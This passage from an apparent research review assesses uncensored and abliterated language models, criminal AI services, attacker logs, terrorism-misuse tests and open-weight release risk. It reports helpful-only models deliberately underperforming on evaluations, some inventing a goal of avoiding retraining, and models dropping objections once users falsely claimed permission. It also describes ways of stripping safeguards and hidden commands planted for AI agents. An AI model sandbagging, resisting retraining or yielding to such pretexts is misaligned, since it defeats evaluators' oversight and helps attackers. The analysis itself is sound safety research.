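OpenAI had somewhat better results. Wang and colleagues examined a helpful-only GPT-4o, which OpenAI made by filtering refusals and safety-related requests out of the training data, then rewarding the model for answering everything. On 44 questions chosen to bring out misalignment, it scored 7% for misalignment. The bad answers were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the researchers found no general misalignment. The later study used different questions and grading, so the 7% doesn't show how much better this model did than Jinx.

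A helpful-only model may also react differently to further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a helpful-only version of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, and it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version did. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

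This is a reason for caution when training attacker models, which often involves rewarding harmful behaviour. A tester who starts with a helpful-only model might end up with one that also behaves badly when it isn't generating attacks. However, Wang and colleagues rewarded bad advice, not successful attacks, so someone would need to test whether rewarding attacks has the same effect.

### Giving the model a consistent character

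The helpful-only study suggests that developers can fix much of this by teaching a model what it is supposed to be. The study expanded the models' training with questions and answers about a "constitution" written to describe a helpful-only assistant. In a second version, the models also trained on invented documents based on the constitution.

Both versions still complied with most harmful requests, but they gave fewer misaligned answers and rarely disowned what they had done. They were also better at refusing when an operator told them to, and the Qwen models gave fewer censored or one-sided answers about China. To check whether the misalignment was still present but hidden, the researchers gave the models harmful requests before asking them questions about seeking power. The models trained on the documents became slightly more misaligned after these requests, but far less so than other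 helpful-only models.

The remedy left several problems:

- The models still often agreed with users' delusions, although some of the training was meant to prevent this.
- Those trained on the invented documents deliberately underperformed more often than ordinary models did. Sometimes they did so without any assigned goal, after inventing one such as avoiding retraining.
- Some still described themselves as helpful, honest and harmless when asked how they had been trained.
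- They gave more misaligned answers when the researchers switched off their reasoning.
- Many helpful-only models, including ones trained this way, ignored a user's distress when answering an unrelated question. An instruction to show compassion partly corrected this.

The increase in deliberate underperformance is the most serious of these for an evaluator. A model trained on the documents describes itself more consistently but may be less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities. The test involved arithmetic and a threat of retraining, so it isn't clear how often such a model would deliberately underperform in a realistic evaluation. A laboratory would be sensible to run such a test on its helpful-only model before relying on that model's scores.

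### Side effects on unrelated decisions

Abliteration doesn't involve training on harmful answers, but *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found that it still has side effects. A commenter on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reported roughly that it leaves the rest of a model's behaviour alone, but that report came from a week of informal tests, and Fafuła's experiment was much larger.

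Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a simulated investment fund. In the experiment, a model played the fund's research director. It read analysts' notes and a debate about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. Fafuła tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and an abliterated copy of each, both from the same uploader. Each model made five predictions for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, which gives 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in total.

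Such predictions are close to guesswork, so a consistent difference between two models probably reflects their inclinations rather than their skill. The originals never refused the task, so fewer refusals of it could not explain any difference.

| Measure | Gemma, change after abliteration | Qwen, change after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
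| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Predictions with the shortest time horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The shift towards optimism is the best supported of these results. Fafuła had predicted it, and it appeared in both model families, whether the market was rising or falling. The other results are exploratory. Qwen became more confident, but Gemma's confidence hardly changed, falling by less than a hundredth of the scale, so Fafuła seems to put too much emphasis on the two moving in opposite directions.

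Fafuła calls the differences a pure side effect. Another possibility is that refusal training also teaches general caution and abliteration removes some of it. The abliterated copy behaves differently from the original either way, but the explanation affects whether a more precise edit could avoid the problem. Fafuła's experiment did not test the effect of removing a random direction from the same models, which would have helped to show whether any edit of this size makes a model more optimistic. The knowledge tests in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* included that comparison.

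The experiment also used only one task, in Polish, and the uploader has not fully published the method used to make the copies. The experiment shows that abliteration can change how a model makes decisions, but not that every abliterated model is more optimistic about everything.

Testers may learn as much from an error in the first run as from the main result. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting conversations, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła noticed, discarded all of that model's results and reran the test with the original file. A tester who doesn't check for this could mistake a formatting error for an effect of removing refusals.

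### Reading the results of a stripped model

Leftover refusals and lost skill both make a model look less dangerous than it is. In an invented example, the original could complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks if it were willing. The stripped copy attempts 90% of them and has kept 85% of the original's success rate. Its score is

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.459, or about 46%.

If the developer had decided to add safeguards at 50%, the model would escape them.

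The tester can correct for refusals by counting only the tasks the copy attempted, which raises the score to 51%. This correction assumes that the refused tasks were no harder than the rest. Correcting for lost skill is more difficult, because the original refuses the harmful tasks and the tester has no score to compare with the copy's. But the tester can give both versions harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty. If the copy succeeds 85% as often as the original on those, dividing 51% by 0.85 recovers the true 60%. The result is an estimate, because it assumes that abliteration lowers success by the same proportion on both kinds of task. Neither correction works if the copy deliberately underperforms on only the harmful tasks.

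A tester can also make the opposite mistake and blame the original model for misalignment that the stripping caused. If a stripped model lies to its user or attacks a system outside its assignment, the tester should test the original in a similar situation that doesn't provoke a refusal. The same doubt applies to the July attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI reduced its models' refusals by retraining them, the retraining could have made them more likely to leave the test, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

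The faults matter less when the tester wants to know what criminals can get. Many people downloaded the Qwen3.5-27B copy, even though its uploader calls it a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation". A bank that wants to know what an ordinary fraudster could do with a downloaded model should test copies like that one, even if their answers are unreliable. Download counts don't measure how many users are criminals, but criminals can find a popular copy as easily as anyone else.

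A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights also has to consider more capable attackers, who can compare several stripped copies, discard the damaged ones or make a better one themselves. The developer should therefore test copies stripped by several methods and pay most attention to the highest score, because a low score from one copy may only mean that its refusals were removed badly.

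## What criminals, extremists and novices gain from them

Researchers have counted uncensored models, searched criminal forums for people selling access to them, read logs that attackers left behind, and run trials in which people attempted dangerous tasks with a model's help. This work gives a fairly good count of the models but shows much less about what people with harmful aims gain from them. A criminal who can't get an uncensored model can still search the web, jailbreak a commercial chatbot or lie to it. The harm added by removing refusals is the difference between what he achieves with an uncensored model and what he would have achieved without one, and very little of the evidence measures that difference.

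### Models and downloads

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". By September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, most of which hold a single model, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million on its own. The repositories made up less than 0.5% of the more than 2 million models on the site.

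The search terms included "roleplay", so the total probably contains some models that nobody had stripped. About 61% of the downloads came from five accounts, one of which hosted 1,593 of the repositories. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a good consumer graphics card.

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. NCITE's researchers found that abliterated models now outnumber those whose safeguards were removed by other methods.

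*Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports a larger total, 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. Lin and colleagues couldn't test every model on Hugging Face, so they relied on how the models were related. A model built from an uncensored one, or trained on data with the refusals removed, is probably uncensored too. They started with 1,218 models that a directory or the models' own Hugging Face pages described as uncensored, and 1,218 that two reviewers confirmed were described as safety-trained. They linked 17,104 candidates to their parent models and training data, then trained a classifier to extend the labels along these links. It correctly classified about 99% of the labelled models held back for testing. The researchers also sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models it had flagged and judged all 84 uncensored, although about 31% of the answers still contained a refusal phrase.

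About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of other uncensored models, which leaves roughly 2,950. The list also includes seven ordinary releases from Mistral, a French AI company, and the research group EleutherAI. Nobody had removed safeguards from these seven, which count as uncensored because they had few to begin with. Multiplying the average number of downloads by the number of models gives about 179 million downloads in all, and the seven account for about 73 million, or 40%. The most downloaded "uncensored" model, with nearly 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose base model from Mistral.

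Lin and colleagues also searched the models' descriptions for what the uploaders said they were for. Many models fall into more than one category.

| Advertised use | Models |
|---|---|
| Uncensored content in general | 5,056 |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted programming | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
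| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Fewer than 4% of the models advertise hacking, and far more advertise sex or fiction. These descriptions reflect what uploaders expect more than what users do, since someone can ask a general uncensored model for malware or use a hacking model for a legitimate test.

Download counts are no better a guide to users. Hugging Face doesn't publish who downloads a model, and someone who runs it on a new rented server each day may download it again each time. People can also fake the counts. In spring 2026, a malicious copy of an OpenAI privacy tool recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours and reached the top of the site's trending list. The count was probably inflated to make the copy look trustworthy, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging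 Face* (2026).

### Services sold to criminals

Malla (2024), the first large study of criminal AI services, examined 212 of them and identified eight underlying models. The services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and generated code to exploit software flaws. Some ran on uncensored models, while others used jailbreaks on ordinary ones.

Lin and colleagues searched directories of AI applications for newer examples and confirmed that 52 web applications used uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 adult stories. Some offered more than one of these. They class 43 of the 52 as malicious, but the total is that high only because it includes adult role-play and stories, much of which is presumably lawful.

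Some of it is harmful, however. Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, reportedly hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse. The service forbids such scenarios and had begun to remove them, but some users disguised new ones to get past the rules.

Despite these totals, only 32 of the 16,106 listings that the researchers collected from three criminal forums concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the services on sale, which is evidence that knowledge spreads among criminals. The researchers searched by model name, so they would have missed sellers who concealed which model they used.

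Many sellers have a reason to conceal which model their service is built on. In August 2026, someone using the name Optimus_Prime advertised a service called Luciferus on the Exploit forum as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos could not verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Three subscriptions were listed on the forum at $35 to $75 a month, but the service's website listed tiers with different names at $22 to about $47.

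Sophos asked the cheapest tier of Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely. It returned source code and an explanation in Russian. Sophos did not run the code, so the test shows that Luciferus will answer such a request but not that the code works.

Other services sold as "uncensored" depend on commercial models. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks traced new versions of WormGPT, a well-known brand of criminal chatbot, to xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. The Record quotes Cato's conclusion that the sellers had adapted existing models rather than built new ones. ThreatDown, another security company, described a service called Kriminal that resold jailbroken Grok.

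xAI can close the accounts behind a service that runs on Grok or block the jailbreak it uses, but Alibaba can't stop a seller from running a copy of Qwen on their own server. Sophos therefore expects services like Luciferus to last longer. Such services also weakly suggest that jailbreaks are a nuisance to criminals, since a seller would struggle to promote an alternative if jailbreaks already worked reliably. Many buyers could download a similar model for free, so they are probably paying for convenience.

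### What attackers use in practice

An advertisement doesn't show that anyone used the product in an attack. Better evidence comes from Cisco's security research group, Talos, which collected logs of attackers' conversations with AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. The attackers rarely needed an elaborate jailbreak, because usually they could just claim to have permission. Some said they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition, and others split the work into innocent-looking pieces.

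In one case, a person with little understanding of programming claimed to be testing a home network and got a model to build a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object when the conversation turned to a network of hacked Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of which the user seemed to control. After that, the user had to keep arguing with the model to get repairs and improvements. With a stripped model, the user would not have had to argue, but the code might still have had bugs.

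Another model helped someone email tens of millions of old addresses to find out which were still active. It first objected that the recipients had not signed up and that the messages came close to phishing. It dropped the objection when the sender claimed that the addresses came from his own former users, although it had access to records that contradicted him. The model did most of the technical work, but poorly, and the system for proving that the messages were genuine never worked during the period the logs cover.

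Talos concluded that an attacker's own skill largely determines what AI adds. Beginners produced crude tools they could not improve, while experts built effective hacking platforms or searched for previously unknown flaws on a large scale. This qualifies the argument that removing refusals helps the unskilled most, because experts seem to gain more from each answer, even though refusals may hold beginners back more often.

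Talos saw one attacker give up on a model that refused and switch to an uncensored one, which completed the task. This is direct evidence that criminals sometimes use uncensored models, and that they sometimes do so because another model refused. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Talos recovered logs from tools that mostly connect to commercial models, and only from people careless enough to leave them behind.

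Forum posts also suggest that criminals want access to commercial models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes brokers who sell access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and criminals who try to hire people skilled at writing prompts. One seller advertised a version of Cobalt Strike, the intrusion tool, that connects to Claude. But Sophos did not verify many of the claims, and some forum members doubted that AI was much use or worried that it would take their work. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied more than 160 forum conversations over seven months and found growing curiosity about AI, but this does not prove that AI has changed criminals' results.

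Criminals can use uncensored models alongside commercial ones. Cyberoo, a security company, describes a forum thread in which criminals discussed combining commercial and abliterated models, using each for different tasks. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which researchers wrote basic ransomware with an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that had safeguards. A criminal might do the same, using the uncensored model only for requests that the more capable one refuses.

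State-backed groups have used ordinary models too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations after telling the model that the work was defensive testing. Earlier that year, Ukraine's cyber response team described malware that sent requests over the internet to an ordinary Qwen programming model. The team linked the malware to the Russian group APT28.

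None of these observers can see the whole picture:

| Observer | What it can see | What it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| A company that hosts a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Requests to its own model, and the accounts behind them | Stripped models that run on the attacker's computer |
| A security company that recovers attackers' files | Conversations and tools that attackers left behind | Careful attackers, and software that keeps no logs |
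| Researchers who read criminal forums | Advertisements, advice and boasts | Private use, and whether the products work |

Google and Microsoft host models and investigate attacks on their customers, so they can see more than a company that only runs a chatbot. But malware rarely shows which model was used to write it, and even these companies can't reliably tell whether an attacker ran a model stripped of its safeguards on their own computer.

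The available evidence suggests that serious attackers mostly misuse commercial or ordinary open-weight models. They have good reason to, since the best commercial models are more capable and a plausible lie often gets past their safeguards. This conclusion is tentative because all the evidence undercounts local use. It could also stop being true if companies got better at detecting lies, which would make models with their safeguards removed more attractive.

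### Help for terrorists

In the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley describes a pilot in which his organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, tested how readily models help with terrorism. The team had identified 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight. Two of the 27 were stripped models that anyone could download. Each prompt was a single text message, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The team worded the requests with a harmful purpose, a harmless one such as research, or no stated purpose. It graded nearly 2,500 answers.

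| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Answers that refused completely | 57% |
| Answers that warned of the danger, then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Answers that gave real help, beyond an ordinary search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance with the same requests presented as research | 42% |
| Refusal of requests about explosives | About 80% |
| Compliance with requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations | About two thirds |
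| Compliance by the two stripped models | 89% and 100% |

The two stripped models clearly complied most, but ordinary models gave most of the harmful answers. If all 27 models gave the same number of answers, the stripped models produced only 2 in every 27. Even if all of those gave real help, at least 28% of the ordinary models' answers must also have given real help for the overall share to reach a third. Hadley therefore thinks the safeguards of ordinary models are weak too.

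The wording of a request matters just as much for judging what a stripped model adds. A user who admits to planning an attack gets help from the models as a group 17% of the time. Claiming to be a researcher, which takes no technical skill, can raise that to 42%. For someone willing to lie, a stripped model therefore adds less than the full increase from 17% to nearly 100%. The team rightly tested the stripped models against their standard counterparts, but Hadley's article doesn't give the counterparts' scores.

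Hadley measures uplift (how much better a person does with a model than with other available means) more carefully than a simple count of refusals would. For each prompt, the team had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Nine models gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

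This evidence about the models' answers is worrying, but it is less informative about attackers. The search agent may have missed something a determined person would find, and nobody tested whether people could follow the instructions. The article also gives no separate uplift score for the stripped models, which complied more often. A small or damaged model might still give worse answers than a capable one that refuses half the time.

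Hadley also says his organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The article doesn't separate stripped models from ordinary ones, and a link to a death doesn't mean the attack would have failed without AI.

Reports about models stripped of their safeguards are mostly anecdotes. WXXI News, citing the Counter Extremism Project, reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The claim might be true, but people in such groups also boast, and a model described as uncensored may still have safeguards.

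Producing propaganda takes less skill than building a bomb. Lin and colleagues found an application called HitlerGPT, whose makers had trained a model with only 410 million parameters on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. It answered nearly all of 192 hateful prompts, while two ordinary models refused more than 90% of them. The model could run on almost any computer, so limits on the most powerful models would not prevent this kind of use.

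### Trials with novices

A human trial can measure uplift more directly by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), the largest such trial in a laboratory, randomly assigned 153 novices to the two groups. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. In 2025, before releasing Claude 4, Anthropic tested a different stage by asking people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, summarises the design of Anthropic's trial, and Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4 gives the scores.

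| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors |
| Task | Practical laboratory work | A written plan, in up to two days |
| Measure | Share who completed the main sequence of tasks | Average score on a detailed marking scheme |
| Internet only | 6.6% | 25% |
| With a model | 5.2% | 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, 63% with Claude Opus 4 |

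The two results are compatible because a model can help someone write a better plan without giving them the practical skill to carry it out. In the laboratory, four people with a model and five without completed the work, a difference well within chance. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, such as growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant either.

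The laboratory trial can't rule out a meaningful effect, because so few people in either group finished. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference to the few who came close.

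Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its trial, so the scores reflect what Claude could contribute when it didn't refuse. Hong and colleagues' result applies to uncensored models only to the extent that their participants' models answered freely. If safeguards blocked useful answers, an uncensored model of the same ability might have helped more. The difference would probably be smaller for growing cells, a routine task in biology, than for work with viruses.

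Neither trial isolates the effect of removing refusals. That would take a third group, so that one group had only the internet, one had an ordinary model, and one had the same model with its refusals removed. The difference between the last two groups would show how much removing refusals helps. It might be small if people could get answers from the ordinary model by rephrasing their questions, or large if that model blocked a crucial step. A realistic trial would also use open-weight models with their refusals removed, since ordinary criminals can't get Claude without safeguards.

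The results are also getting old. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, and the best open-weight models are probably now more capable than the commercial models of mid-2025. Planning a biological attack is also an unusual crime, so trials on fraud or simple malware would be more informative about the people most likely to misuse a downloaded model.

### Malware in the models themselves

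People who download uncensored models can also become victims. The security firm malspark found five malicious models on Hugging Face, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November 2026. By 29 November, Hugging Face had removed all five, and the download count had reached 2,807 (黃, 2026, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*).

Most of those people were probably never infected. According to 黃, the attackers first published clean models to attract users and only activated the trap on 26 November. In the best-studied case, the model answered normally except that each reply began with a command. Chatting with it did nothing to the computer, and the hidden program started only if the user ran the command, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The program let the attackers steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam.

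The three models with hidden instructions for AI agents were more dangerous to people who let agents run commands without asking. Researchers could not recover the script that the instructions pointed to, so nobody knows what it would have done.

This danger extends beyond uncensored models. The fake OpenAI privacy tool also carried malware, and only one of the six other repositories that researchers linked to it had "uncensored" in its name, according to The Hacker News. But the original developer doesn't offer an uncensored version, so people who want one usually have to trust an anonymous uploader, which makes them convenient targets.

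### How far the evidence goes

Anyone can get a model that complies with most harmful requests, and some people sell such models to criminals. Talos's logs also show that at least one attacker used such a model after a different one refused.

The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that capable attackers get more from commercial models than from stripped ones, and that stripped models mainly save people the trouble of lying or finding a new jailbreak. For extremists, encouragement from a model that never objects may matter as much as the information it provides, but no trial described here measured this.

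Nobody knows how many of the people who download these models intend harm. None of the cases here is clearly an attack that would have failed without a stripped model, though such a case would be hard to recognise if the model ran on the attacker's own computer. A three-group trial could measure how much the missing refusals help people who misuse these models, but not how many people do so.

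## What one more release adds, and whether it can be prevented

Someone deciding whether to publish a model doesn't need to know how much harm all uncensored models do together. The decision turns on marginal risk, the harm that this release would add to what people can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed this standard for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They set out six steps for estimating it:

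1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

They checked earlier studies against these steps and concluded that the studies could not establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also thought people disagreed about open models partly because those studies covered different steps and made different assumptions.

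Kapoor and colleagues compared open-weight models with older technology, such as search engines. For a stripped model in 2026, the more important comparison is with the other models an attacker could download or deceive.

### Illustration 1: withholding one stripped copy

Suppose a developer releases a new open-weight model, and others will publish good stripped copies within three days. Attackers who use stripped copies do d units of damage a day. A group that strips the model on the first day has to decide whether to publish its copy.

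Suppose attackers do d of damage each day once they have a copy of the model. If a group publishes its copy on the first day, attackers do 365d of damage over the year. If the group withholds it, they start three days later, when another copy becomes available, and do 362d. Withholding the copy prevents 3d of damage, or 0.8% of the total. A group that finishes on the fourth day prevents nothing by withholding its copy, unless that copy is better or easier to use than those already available.

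Three days may be generous, given the 90 minutes that Weidmann reports for Gemma 4.

### Illustration 2: publishing a laboratory's helpful-only model

Suppose a laboratory has a closed helpful-only model that is 4 to 7 months ahead of the best open-weight models. If the laboratory publishes the weights, attackers get that level of ability roughly 120 to 210 days early. The release adds 120d to 210d, or 40 to 70 times as much as in the first illustration. The true ratio is probably higher, because attackers could do more damage per day with a more capable model.

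Even 210 days could be too low. Other developers could use the published weights as a starting point for their own models, so later open-weight models would arrive sooner too. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got the improvement from further training. The laboratory could also have an unreleased model further ahead than anything it sells.

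Defenders would also get the published model. If they gained more from it than attackers did, d would be negative and the same arithmetic would favour release. Either way, the stakes are much higher in the second case, even though both models comply with nearly everything, because the added risk depends mainly on how much more capable the underlying model is than those attackers already have.

### How far open-weight models trail

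The figure of 4 to 7 months comes from AISI's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* For each open-weight model, AISI looked for closed models that did about as well and compared the release dates. It tested the models on 70 short computer security tasks, the hardest of which usually require an expert with ten years' experience, and on simulated company networks, where the model has to carry out a whole attack. Taking over one of these networks, which has about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, and AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

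Two other organisations have made similar estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several cyber benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Open-weight model | Source and test | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | Not named | 6 to 10 months |
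| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined score | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, Epoch's index | Not named | 6 to 7 months |

AISI treats the result from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model gets stuck, AISI can't tell from the test whether it lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may slightly underestimate them. The figures apply only to computer security, and in biology an open-weight model could be closer to the frontier or further behind.

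AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, but Barry's later estimate for a newer model is larger than most of AISI's. The two results make it risky to assume that the gap will keep shrinking, though they don't show that it has grown again, because their methods differ. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large improvements that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

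### What stripping adds to a model that rarely refuses

CAISI's measured results allow a rough comparison. Its main test of exploit-writing, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how much control the model's exploits achieve. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten of these tasks to see whether it would refuse, and it never did, as in SaferAI's tests. A copy with its refusals removed would therefore have added roughly nothing to what attackers could do on this test, whereas publishing the weights of Mythos Preview would have added about 36 points.

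Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, falls between the two. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it a score of 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also got further through the simulated network, reaching step 17 on average instead of step 11, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. However, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable closed models did so on about half the vulnerabilities. An ordinary release like this can add more to attackers' abilities than all the stripped copies of the previous model.

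Stripping adds more when the original model refuses requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. It also refused some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models did. CAISI didn't test a stripped version, so its results don't show how good the answers to the refused requests would have been. For hacking, an attacker who leaves out his purpose can already get most of what a stripped copy offers. That may not work for questions about pathogens, because the subject itself reveals the danger.

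### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to assess the model's security and strengthen its safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

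Z.ai's own tests suggested that GLM-5.3 warranted caution. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It was weaker at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with Mythos 5's 78.0%. It completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181. Pixel Magazine attributed the same 84.5% and 105 tasks to a startup's "unguarded" model. Those were probably Z.ai's scores for the original GLM-5.3, in which case they don't measure how well the stripped version works.

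According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and more refusal training. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Most of these measures work only while Z.ai runs the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs a model can switch off filters that are separate from it. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

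*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with its partners. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the release was around 28 August. Abliteration.ai launched a version with the refusals removed before the end of the month, so they probably lasted a few days at most.

The delay still helped more than withholding a stripped copy would have, because it applied to the underlying model and nobody else could end it early. Defenders with early access had two weeks to look for flaws that attackers would soon be able to find. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in total, over 1,000 of them serious. But a flaw remains just as dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it, and two weeks is a short time for that. Anthropic's partners had months with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 arrived, and Anthropic says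 they found more than 10,000 flaws.

### GLM-5.3 with and without its refusals

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* gives the main results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 harder tasks from Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

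Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3's weights from late August, which would put the gap on these tasks at four to five months. An open-weight model seems to have matched the improvement that AISI was unsure about in July, at least for writing exploits. Researchers also used GLM-5.3 on software whose flaws were not yet known. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes one session in which the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

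Anthropic then abliterated the model, which cost about $4,400 in computing. The stripped copy refused 2%, 3% and 12% of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did about as well as the original on science and lost only a few percent on some of the cyber tests, which is little damage compared with what Young and others found in some smaller models. In simulated attacks, two simple ways of getting round the original's refusals worked 64% and 92% of the time, while the stripped copy complied every time. ITmedia cautions that Anthropic obtained these figures under different conditions, so they don't measure exactly how much abliteration adds.

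Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so independent results are useful. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes the security company Irregular's tests of the official weights. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated multistage attacks and completed 3 at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. These results support Anthropic's account of the model's ability, but also suggest that stripping out refusals adds little for this kind of work.

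Irregular also found that when GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by detecting what changed, but that wouldn't help it find a flaw that was there all along. Closed models also used memorized code, so memorization may inflate all the models' scores on this test without changing the gap much.

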